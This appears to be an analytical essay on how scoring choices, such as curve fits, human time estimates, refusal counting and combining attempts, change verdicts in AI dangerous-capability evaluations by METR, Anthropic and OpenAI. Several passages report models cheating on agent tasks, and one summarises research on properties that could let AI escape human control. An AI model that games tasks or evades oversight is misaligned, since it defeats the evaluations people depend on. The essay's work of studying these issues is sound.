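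Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of six-hour tasks, and two curves both pass through that point. The curve with a slope of 0.6 falls to 50% at about 11.8 hours, and the one with a slope of 1 does so at 9 hours. After the failures on short tasks were removed, the program fit a steeper curve for Opus 4.6. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, while its 50% horizon fell.

Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon fell substantially in this experiment. Its 50% horizon is near the upper end of the suite's task lengths, and the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the curve. Weaker models have plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than their 50% horizons.

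According to METR's limitations note, a model's 80% horizon can go down when the model gets better at the hard tasks it solves about 20% of the time, because the fitted curve has only two parameters and can't fit both ends separately.

A mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 had also made the curves too shallow. The fitting program subtracted a penalty based on *β*² to discourage extreme values, which is called regularisation. Removing its effect cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The mistake had tended to make the 50% horizons of weak models too short. This is probably because a shallower curve moves the 50% point further from most of the tasks, and for weak models that point is at the short end of the suite.

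### Other curves

An AI model's success rate need not follow a logistic curve, so the March note also tests 11 alternatives. One caps the chance of success at 99.5% to allow for careless mistakes on even the easiest tasks. Another uses a curve that approaches 100% much more slowly. The simplest averages the success rate over tasks within a factor of two in length, without using a formula for the curve.

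For recent models, reasonable alternative curves cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Many of these curves would therefore give a more worrying result to a developer who used the 80% horizon because they cared about reliable work, and a more reassuring result to one who used the 50% horizon.

To compare the curves, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all the models predicted them best. With that curve, Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. That seems a better starting point than 12 hours, since estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information.

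The choice of curve may affect a model's measured horizon more than its rank among other models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses problems from a website of mathematical programming puzzles to compare METR's logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially as human time increases. The two curves gave closely matching rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. But exponential decay in its simplest form fixes the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon were 12 hours, the 80% horizon would be almost four hours, compared with 1.2 hours from a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6.

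### Thirty-four public tasks

The instructions and solutions for 34 of METR's 228 tasks are public online, so an evaluator might reasonably leave those tasks out in case a model has seen them in training. Leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10% for most models, but for Opus 4.6 it reduces the horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that difference comes from RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. On four of them, success rates rose from 0% to 100%, 25% to 100%, 25% to 86% and 50% to 100% between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

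The evidence is against memorisation as the explanation. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model is also good at optimisation tasks in general. So excluding the public tasks probably discards real evidence of ability, although including them means that a handful of optimisation tasks add almost five hours to a horizon that people read as a measure of software work in general.

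*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the raw results for the longest tasks. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated human times of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Like the time horizon, these counts depend on the estimated human times, but they don't depend on a fitted curve, and they show how little data there is on tasks this long.

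### Errors in the human times

The fit treats each task's human time as exact. METR's March note estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. A task recorded as taking 12 hours could easily be a four-hour task. Averaging reduces the error where several people succeeded, and with four successful attempts the 80% range should narrow to a factor of about 1.6. But the longest tasks have the fewest measurements. When METR expanded the suite in January 2026, only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human times.

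These errors make the longest recorded times too long on average. If two tasks would both take ten hours, and METR records one as five hours and the other as 20, only the second joins the longest tasks in the suite. The overestimates lengthen the horizons of the models that can solve those tasks.

One crude correction is to treat every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This cuts the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. METR also used SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"), which adds random error to the human times, measures how much the horizon grows, and extends that trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no error. For Opus 4.6, this gives a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the published figure. METR warns against relying on this number. Adding as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%.

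Not all corrections lower the time horizon. METR uses only successful human attempts, so if four people try a task and only the quickest finishes, that person's time becomes the length of the task. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The same increase would raise the 12-hour horizon to between 15 and 18 hours, undoing most or all of the reduction from the single-slope curve.

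### How far the intervals reach

The alternatives for Opus 4.6 can be set beside each other.

| Calculation | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Tasks under 15 minutes all count as successes | about 9 hours |
| Single slope for all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| SIMEX correction for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
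| Private tasks only, with SIMEX correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

If the cut-off were ten hours, only the standard method would put the model above it. But METR says nearly all of these results are compatible with the published one, because the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the combined correction in the last row falls just inside that interval.

METR calculates the interval by resampling. It draws task families at random from the existing set, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, then does the same for the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task. It fits the curve again to the new data and repeats the process many times. The interval shows how much the horizon might have changed if METR had written different tasks of the same kind, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty. For recent models, the interval often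 runs from about half the estimate to about double it.

However, a changed result is still different even if it stays inside the interval. The interval also leaves out errors in the human times and doubts about the shape of the curve, which add to the uncertainty it measures. Random errors in the human times may add only a modest amount. ErnestScribbler found that including them widened the intervals by 14%. An error that affected all the times in the same direction would matter far more. If it were as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds, it would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

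More long tasks would narrow the intervals. When METR expanded its suite in January 2026, the upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and its upper limit was more than five times its estimate.

Even with many more long tasks in the suite, it might be unclear what a very long horizon means. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each do one. Cotra suspects that many months-long software projects are also, at least in part, collections of shorter jobs. If so, a model that could reliably complete two-week tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size, and the difference between a 100-hour and a 1,000-hour horizon would be a poor guide to what it could do.

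### Are longer tasks evenly harder?

METR's curve assumes that multiplying a task's length by ten makes it harder by the same amount, however long the task is to begin with. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on all 228 tasks and 26 AI models by replacing the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve.

The fitted curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both appear as equal tenfold jumps on METR's chart. For models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, the new estimates sometimes fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

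For the strongest models, the new curves almost matched the single-slope logistic curve that Nguyen and Fithian used for comparison, so the match doesn't favour a time horizon of 12 hours over one of 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6. It suggests that once the models share a slope, further changes to the curve make little difference at the top of the current suite. Nobody knows whether the relationship stays straight beyond 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that it could flatten again.

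They also found that repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, as GPT-5's did. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each AI model an ability score, which is based on its results across all the tasks and isn't converted into hours. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. METR's chart therefore seems to rank the models' capabilities well, even where the number of minutes it gives for a model is wrong.

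### The doubling time

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the 50% horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The method of calculation affects this trend much less than it affects any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler's variations on the calculation changed the doubling time by less than 10%, even those that changed individual horizons by far more.

A doubling time depends on the ratio between horizons, so an error that scales every human time by the same factor doesn't change it. Suppose two models released a year apart have horizons of one hour and eight hours. That is three doublings in 12 months, or one every four months. If all the human times were 2.3 times too long, the true horizons would be about 26 minutes and 3.5 hours, which is still three doublings.

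An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, and asks METR for the data to check. If those people finished in half the time that the people on easier tasks would have needed, the eight-hour horizon should be 16 hours. The horizon would then have doubled four times in the year, or once every three months.

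An error in the newest model's estimated horizon also affects the trend less when the record is long. Cutting one horizon by 36%, as SIMEX did for Opus 4.6, removes about two thirds of a doubling. That hardly matters over six years, which contain about ten doublings if the horizon doubles every seven months, but it can matter quite a lot over a single year.

The doubling time can change over the years even if it is robust to the method. In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues put it at about 3.6 months, roughly half the earlier figure of seven months. The tasks differ from the older ones, but a rough calculation also suggests that the doubling time has shortened. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026, which is nearly five doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. If the 27 hours were twice the true figure, the doubling time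 would be 5.3 months, still shorter than seven. So even a large error in the newest model's horizon would be unlikely to account for the acceleration, although it could change the verdict on that model.

The trend also depends on what the horizon is meant to measure. METR found in January 2026 that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks, but dropping the fixed 50% success rate changes it more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead looks for the task length at which a model succeeds as often as people do. People fail more often on long tasks, so the required success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The weak point of this method is the human success rate, which METR gives little weight because its contractors had poor incentives to finish long tasks, and someone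 who gave up after six hours may have been able to do the work. The post argues that comparing models with people is the better guide to when models will match them, even with imperfect data.

The November update also compares models with skilled people on the same tasks. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the people tested. This comparison doesn't require fitting a curve or estimating performance beyond the longest task, but it still depends on who the people were and how hard they tried.

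## Which scoring choices change a threshold verdict

Estimates of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon range from about 5 to 12 hours, depending on how it is calculated. The choice of method changes a verdict only if the cut-off falls within that range. Developers publish few numerical cut-offs relative to the length of their system cards, and the consequences of crossing one vary widely between tests.

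### How developers use cut-offs

Some cut-offs can rule a capability out but can't confirm it. In Anthropic's internal test CoBench, a model gets the company's code, logs and messages as they were on a past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 estimates that a model able to replace the company's research staff would score at least 85%. OpenAI used similar reasoning to conclude that GPT-5.4 did not reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement, which is the level of a good mid-career research engineer. One of OpenAI's tests has 20 problems that each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day, and the best model solved 8.33%.

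Developers also use some cut-offs as early warnings. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced its Frontier Safety Framework, it promised "early warning evaluations" that would alert it before a model reached a Critical Capability Level, its term for a capability threshold. Version 3.1 adds Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger an assessment and some safeguards at an earlier stage, according to the summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. If a scoring choice changes the verdict at an alert threshold, the developer may only have to do some extra testing.

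GPT-5.4 met OpenAI's "canary" thresholds for cyber capability on all three tests (hacking challenges, attacks on web applications and simulated networks), so OpenAI could not rule out High capability and treated the model as High. OpenAI regards success on all three as necessary but not sufficient for High capability, so a stricter scoring rule on just one test could have let OpenAI rule it out. This is most likely on the web application test, because OpenAI scores it by the average attempt and scores the other two more generously.

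Many cut-offs come from comparing models with experts, so developers have to choose which expert score to use. OpenAI uses the median expert on SecureBio's virology troubleshooting questions (22.1%), a consensus of experts on two other biology tests (54% and 80%), and the 80th-percentile expert on a fourth (36.4%). Anthropic describes the same 22.1% as an average. On a test of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic uses both the 75th percentile of 57 human participants and the best participant's score as benchmarks.

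For their highest thresholds, developers rely mostly on overall judgement. Anthropic's second threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-2, covers models that could stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold covers models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out this level of capability in its upcoming Astra model. OpenAI (2026) later released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level.

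### Margins in published results

The table lists published results beside their cut-offs. It leaves out cyber tests because, in the text of the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI gives no passing score for its canary thresholds, and Anthropic defines its cyber tiers by what a model can do rather than by a score.

| Test and model | Score | Cut-off | Scoring rule | Margin | Could scoring change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
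| Long virology task 1, Mythos 5.1 | 81% | Above 80% | End-to-end score | 1 point above | Yes |
| Long virology task 2, Mythos 5.1 | 87% | Above 80% | End-to-end score | 7 points above | Yes |
| Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5.1 | 58% | 22.1% | All-or-nothing, mean of attempts | 36 points above | No |
| Evading DNA order screening, Mythos 5.1 | 1 of 10 pathogens | 10 of 10 | All five criteria | 9 pathogens below | Only with a different cut-off |
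| Tacit biology knowledge, GPT-5.4 | Above or below | 80% | Two rules for refusals | Depends on the rule | Observed flip |
| RNA prediction, Mythos 5.1 | Only the best attempts beat the top person | Best of 57 people | Mean of eight attempts | Below | Observed flip |
| Reinforcement learning task, Opus 4.5 | 0.975 | Above 0.9 | Best attempt | 0.075 above | Observed flip |
| Software repair, Opus 4.5 | 47% | Above 50% | Mean of ten attempts | 3 points below | Yes |
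| Time horizon, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 20 hours | Cheating fails | Factor of 7 below | Not for the model itself |
| Pace of AI progress at Anthropic | 1.9 times the old rate | 2 times | Trend in a capability index | 0.1 below | Yes |

(The 20 hours in the time horizon row is a level that METR still considered low risk, so a model above it would not automatically count as dangerous.)

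The first virology task has the smallest margin. Mythos Preview also scored 81% on it, according to *Section 2*. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported the best of five attempts on this task. If the 81% is also a best-of-five score, the mean is probably below 80%.

A score can easily move by more than one point, as happened when Anthropic rewrote its version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to support newer models' reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% on the old version and 55% on the new one, while Mythos 5 went from 56% to 59%, so the two models swapped places. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, which is reasonable for models more than 30 points above the cut-off, but a three-point drop on the first virology task would have changed the result.

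That flip would still have had little practical effect. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, meaning it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and applies the corresponding safeguards.

The DNA screening test has an unusually demanding cut-off. The model designs DNA fragments that should assemble into parts of a virus while getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. To reach even the "low concern" level, it has to meet all five criteria for all ten pathogens with at least one method, although an attacker needs only one pathogen. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria exactly once, so it would have just reached a cut-off of one pathogen. Anthropic plans to drop the test and warns that the automatic grader may reject some valid designs and accept others that would not work.

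### Flips in the published results

OpenAI's test of tacit biology knowledge is the clearest case of a scoring rule changing a result on a knowledge test. OpenAI built the multiple-choice questions with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and never published them. Models refuse some questions or answer them only partly, so OpenAI reports both the original score and one that counts those replies as successes. GPT-5.4 and two earlier models fall short of the experts' 80% on the original score but beat it when refusals and partial answers count as successes.

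Suppose a model gets 74 of 100 questions right and refuses 10. It scores 74% if refusals count as wrong and 84% if they count as right. The higher figure is an upper limit, because a model would rarely get every refused question right. The two published scores are not enough to determine how the model compares with experts, but testing a helpful-only version could settle it. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.4 as High in biology, so its safeguards did not depend on this comparison.

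The verdict on the RNA test depends on how the model's attempts are combined. Participants study a set of sequences with measured scores, then predict the scores of new ones. Anthropic's higher benchmark requires the model's mean score over eight attempts to exceed the best human score. Mythos 5.1's mean beat the 90th percentile of the human participants, which met only the lower benchmark. At least one of its attempts beat the best human score, so a best-of-eight rule would have put it above both benchmarks. The mean is the fairer rule here because each person had only one attempt. The same choice changed the verdict for Opus 4.5 on the reinforcement learning task, where Anthropic used the best attempt.

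A change of verdict caused by question format is harder to demonstrate. Luca Righetti, who has criticised OpenAI's weapons tests as unclear, points out that o1-preview scored 81% on ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about faulty laboratory protocols, compared with 79% for human experts. OpenAI later rewrote 108 of the questions as open-ended questions, and all the models in the GPT-5.4 card fell short of the experts' 54%. Removing the answer options probably explains much of why these newer models lost to experts when an older one had beaten them, but the two comparisons used different experts, and OpenAI's baseline is a consensus, which may be harder to beat than an average individual.

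Changing the test can also change the verdict. On BioLP-bench, another test of laboratory protocols, o1-preview scored 36% and experts scored 38%. Righetti sees no conflict with the ProtocolQA result, since BioLP-bench was about twice as hard for both people and the model. But if the verdict depended only on whether the model beat the experts, the two tests would give opposite verdicts, each by a margin of two points.

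### Which choices matter most

The size of a scoring effect doesn't reliably predict whether it will change the verdict, because some choices move the cut-off along with the model's score. In the VCT illustration, switching from all-or-nothing to per-part credit raised o3's score by about 40 points and the experts' score by about 50, and o3 stayed ahead. The verdict is more likely to change when only one side is rescored or when the cut-off is fixed, for example at 80%.

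The rankings below therefore start with choices that have been observed to change a verdict, then order the rest by comparing their likely effect on a current model with published margins. The order is a judgement, because several of the effects come from small or old models, or from tests unrelated to weapons.

| Choice on knowledge tests | Size of effect | Evidence that it can flip a verdict |
|---|---|---|
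| 1. Counting refusals | At most the share of questions refused | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
| 2. Showing answer options | Over 20 points on GPQA-Diamond | Inference, supported by ProtocolQA |
| 3. Grader of written answers | 18 points for one AI grader of hazardous answers | Inference |
| 4. Credit for parts of an answer | About 40 points in the VCT illustration | Inference, weaker if experts are rescored too |
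| 5. Answer extraction | Usually under 1 point for frontier models, 28 in one faulty set-up | Inference |
| 6. Wording of the prompt | About half a point with a good reader of the replies | None at published margins above 1 point |

For tests with short answers, the choice of grader is among the scoring choices least likely to change a verdict, since changing the grader on hard web-search questions moved average accuracy by less than one point. Answer extraction would be the most likely to change a verdict if the evaluator hadn't checked that the scoring program could read a new model's replies.

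| Choice on autonomy and other agent tests | Size of effect | Evidence that it can flip a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Combining attempts | 11% or 45% for GPT-5.4 on long cyber tasks | Observed for Opus 4.5 and Mythos 5.1 |
| 2. Treatment of cheating | 11 hours or over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol | Inference, since no developer published a cut-off in that range |
| 3. Credit for partial progress | 30% of attacks finished or 69% of steps for Mythos Preview | Inference |
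| 4. Unit tests or human review | 56% or about 32% of software patches | Inference |
| 5. Time horizon calculation | About 5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 | Inference |

As models improve, the way evaluators score cheating may well become the scoring choice that most affects verdicts. Even a few cheated runs can change a time horizon. In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR marked 14 of 385 runs (fewer than 4%) as failures because the model had cheated, which cut the 50% horizon by more than a quarter, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

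### Has AI research doubled in speed?

The measurement closest to its threshold is of the pace of AI progress inside Anthropic. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress, which Anthropic quantifies as a factor of two.

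METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 estimating that factor. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

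The shape of the trend line also matters. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump that moved the whole line up without making it steeper. Suppose an index normally rises 10 points a year, jumps an extra 8 points with one model, then returns to its old pace. It rises 18 points, or 1.8 times the normal rate, over a year that includes the jump, but only the normal 10 points over a year that starts just after it. Only results from later models can show whether the jump was a one-time gain or the start of a steeper trend.

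The verdict also depends on how much of the acceleration is credited to AI. METR's rough guess is 80%. With a total of 1.9 times the old pace, 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would account for a pace of about 1.7 times the old one. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 refers to a "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration", which could mean that AI alone has to double the pace. On that reading, with AI responsible for 80% of the increase, the total would have to reach 2.25. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, instead reads the policy as requiring that total progress double and that AI be a plausible cause. She concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

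Anthropic's own estimate was just as close to the threshold. In its public report in August, it wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. Readers could not have known from "not yet" alone how small the margin was.

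METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily check either view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, citing commercial secrecy.

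### Scoring the same outputs in every reasonable way

Multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, applies many scoring rules instead of searching for one correct rule. The evaluator lists the reasonable options for each scoring choice, scores the same outputs under every combination, and reports what share of the combinations give a score on each side of the cut-off.

In an invented example, a model answers 200 open questions. A grader finds that 96 answers clearly pass, 14 land exactly on the pass mark and 70 fail. The model refuses the other 20. Reviewers later dispute 20 of the questions, on which the model had 4 clear passes, 2 answers on the mark, 10 failures and 4 refusals. The evaluator has to decide whether an answer on the mark passes, whether refusals count as wrong or drop out, and whether to keep the disputed questions. That gives eight combinations:

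| Questions | Refusals | Answers on the mark fail | Answers on the mark pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | Wrong | 48.0% | 55.0% |
| All 200 | Dropped | 53.3% | 61.1% |
| 180 undisputed | Wrong | 51.1% | 57.8% |
| 180 undisputed | Dropped | 56.1% | 63.4% |

The model scores above a 54% cut-off in five of the eight combinations and below it in three. With a cut-off of 45% or 65%, the verdict would be the same whichever combination the evaluator used.

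The rule for borderline answers is the choice to settle first, because changing it flips the verdict in three of the grid's four rows. Changing the treatment of refusals flips the verdict in only one of four comparisons, as does removing the disputed questions. Rereading the 14 borderline answers would therefore be more useful here than spending the same time on the refusals.

The share of combinations above the cut-off, five of eight, isn't a 62.5% probability that the model has the capability, because the combinations aren't equally sensible and an evaluator could change the share by adding more rules of one kind. Some rules may not belong in the grid, such as counting refusals as wrong when the concern is someone who gets around the safeguards. Removing the four combinations that use that rule leaves three of four above the cut-off. The evaluator should also rescore any human baseline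 with the same rules, or the model's score will change from one combination to the next while the cut-off stays fixed.

In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR scored the results under different treatments of cheating, and with and without seven tasks that seemed broken or unclear.

| Treatment of cheating | All tasks | Seven flawed tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 2 hours 42 minutes | 3 hours 28 minutes |
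| Counts as success | About 3 hours 50 minutes | About 5 hours 15 minutes |

The two changes together nearly double the 50% horizon, but neither adds more than about 42% on its own, so an evaluator who tested them one at a time would have missed the size of the combined effect. All four results are far below 20 hours, and METR concluded that its verdict of low risk did not depend on these choices. The bottom right result is probably too high, because METR looked for flawed tasks only among the model's failures, and removing those was bound to help the model.

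A scoring choice that does not change the verdict on today's model can still matter in a forecast. METR also assessed the models that OpenAI might build over the following six months, and projected a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. If the projection grows in proportion to its starting point, counting cheating as success raises it to about 19 hours. Making both changes raises it to about 26 hours, which would exceed the 20 hours that METR had judged still to be low risk. This calculation is rough, and METR did not publish it.

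The range of 1.1 to 2.9 for the pace of progress at Anthropic also comes from trying many analyses. The range alone doesn't show how many of those analyses gave a value above two, which a reader using two as the threshold needs to know.

Researchers can also vary the scoring of a whole body of evidence. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of eight properties that might let an AI system escape human control. Three authors scored each study for whether it measured the right thing, covered all of it and would hold up outside the laboratory, and they settled disagreements by majority vote. For situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, the verdict was "weakly implausible". With the same model outputs, stricter scoring made it "highly implausible",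 and generous scoring could make it "weakly plausible". They describe situational awareness as the most sensitive to measurement of the eight properties. The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, so the verdict is weak evidence about current ones.

### Does it matter if no single score decides?

Critics think developers' conclusions are only loosely connected to test results. Ho and Berg found in 2025 that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They argue that a high score on such a test can't show whether a beginner would have the manual skill or the laboratory that a weapon requires. For many of the other evaluations, developers published so little about the method that readers had to trust the results, and Ho and Berg note that companies have an incentive to test or report too little.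 Righetti has argued that dangerous capability tests should be harder.

Harder tests would help with saturation, but not with a missing cut-off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls Anthropic's threshold decisions "a function of vibes" and asks what higher number would have triggered CB-2. For Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Both figures are informative, but without a cut-off nobody can calculate how far either is from the threshold. Mowshowitz nevertheless agrees with the biology verdict, but disputes the automated research verdict.

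Developers reply that they don't base a verdict on any single score. Anthropic considers its automated biology tests necessary but not sufficient, and combines them with expert testing and trials in which people work with the model. Its most important evidence on automated research is its staff's daily experience of using Mythos 5.1, which did not seem close to replacing them. It has stopped running many of its older tests of automated research because recent models beat the best human scores on them.

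This handles the one-point margin well. It would be foolish to change a model's safeguards because it scored 81% instead of 79% on one virology task, and Anthropic's process makes that unlikely. Overall judgement can also correct for a test that is too easy. Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice as high as the experts on VCT, yet expert testers found that it rarely had new ideas and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch. Ho and Berg reach a similar conclusion. They think the tests gave no strong evidence that Claude Opus 4 could help amateurs build a biological weapon, but that Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards because it couldn't rule this out.

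But overall judgement also involves scoring choices. In the expert testing of Mythos 5.1, reviewers rated how much the model helped on a scale from 0 to 4, where 3 is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist and 4 to consulting a world-leading expert. Two chemistry experts placed the model at the level of a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0. If the first two ratings are taken as 3, the median is 3 but the mean is 2, which means only that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave a 4, so no rule for combining the ratings would have changed the CB-2 verdict. If one of the three had given a 4, Anthropic would have had to decide whether one such rating was enough to change it.

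There are also very few raters. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably does not reach CB-2, but objects that the decision may rest on fewer than ten experts and that no outside organisation checked it. An automated test with hundreds of questions may have other faults, but it has less sampling noise than such a small panel.

A verdict can also depend on how much weight evaluators give to each kind of evidence. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release and found it impressive at speeding up the training of a small language model, where feedback is quick and clear, but below expert level at open-ended research and conceptual argument. METR tentatively concluded that the model could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, because it expects such projects to depend more on judgement than on the skills the model was best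 at. An evaluator who gave the training task more weight might have reached a different verdict. The choice of measure also matters when judging the pace of research. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while the company estimated that it sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two. METR suspects that the staff's figure was too high.

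Relying on overall judgement keeps a verdict from depending on a single fragile score, but it makes the rest of the scoring harder to inspect. If a developer publishes a test's outputs and rules, an outsider can quickly rescore them, which isn't possible with the daily experience of Anthropic's staff or indicators that the company has redacted. This problem is worst when the evidence is close to the threshold. Anthropic described the CB-2 verdict for Mythos 5 as a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

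Anthropic has partly protected itself against a wrong verdict on CB-2. It judged Mythos 5 and 5.1 to be below the threshold but still restricted access to their most sensitive biology capabilities, so reversing the verdict would change less than it otherwise might. It could go further by stating, before testing the next model, which combination of expert ratings and test scores would put that model over the threshold.

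## Fixing the scoring protocol in advance

An evaluator who chooses a scoring rule after seeing the results can choose, even unintentionally, the one that gives the verdict they prefer. A developer's staff may look hard for scoring errors when a model scores above a cut-off but accept the score when it falls below, and an outside critic may do the opposite. Even if every correction is right, the final score can still be biased because nobody looked for errors in the other direction.

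Suppose a model belongs above the cut-off, and each of four reasonable scoring rules has a 25% chance of wrongly putting it below. An evaluator who commits to one rule before the test has a 25% chance of a wrong verdict, while one who tries all four and keeps the lowest score has a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) if the rules err independently. Rules applied to the same outputs tend to err together, so the real figure would probably fall between 25% and 68%.

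In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how six models' scores on safety benchmarks changed when the models ran inside scaffolds, the software that turns a model into an agent. Before the data came in, Gringras committed to using an AI judge to decide which replies were refusals. Classifying refusals by keyword instead would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Gringras had also committed to counting unreadable answers as wrong. Under that rule, Gemini 3 Pro's score on multiple-choice questions fell by 1.6 points in one scaffold. If unreadable answers had been excluded, it would have risen by 0.6 points.

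### Preregistration

Preregistration means writing down the methods and analysis before collecting data, and filing the plan where others can check it. Carro, Burnell and colleagues point out in *PREP-Eval* that most jurisdictions require it for clinical trials, where drug developers had often buried evidence that a drug didn't work or had side effects. Many journals and funders in psychology and physics now require or encourage it, and it tends to reduce false positives. Gringras calls it "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. *PREP-Eval* proposes a version for AI that lets evaluators change the plan if they document and justify each change.

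*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registering the kinds of harm under test, the sampling strategy, the decision criteria and the failure rate the test should be able to detect. That failure rate determines how many tries the test needs. If a model gives no dangerous reply in 300 tries, its true rate could still be about 1%, so a team that wants to detect a rate of one in 1,000 needs far more.

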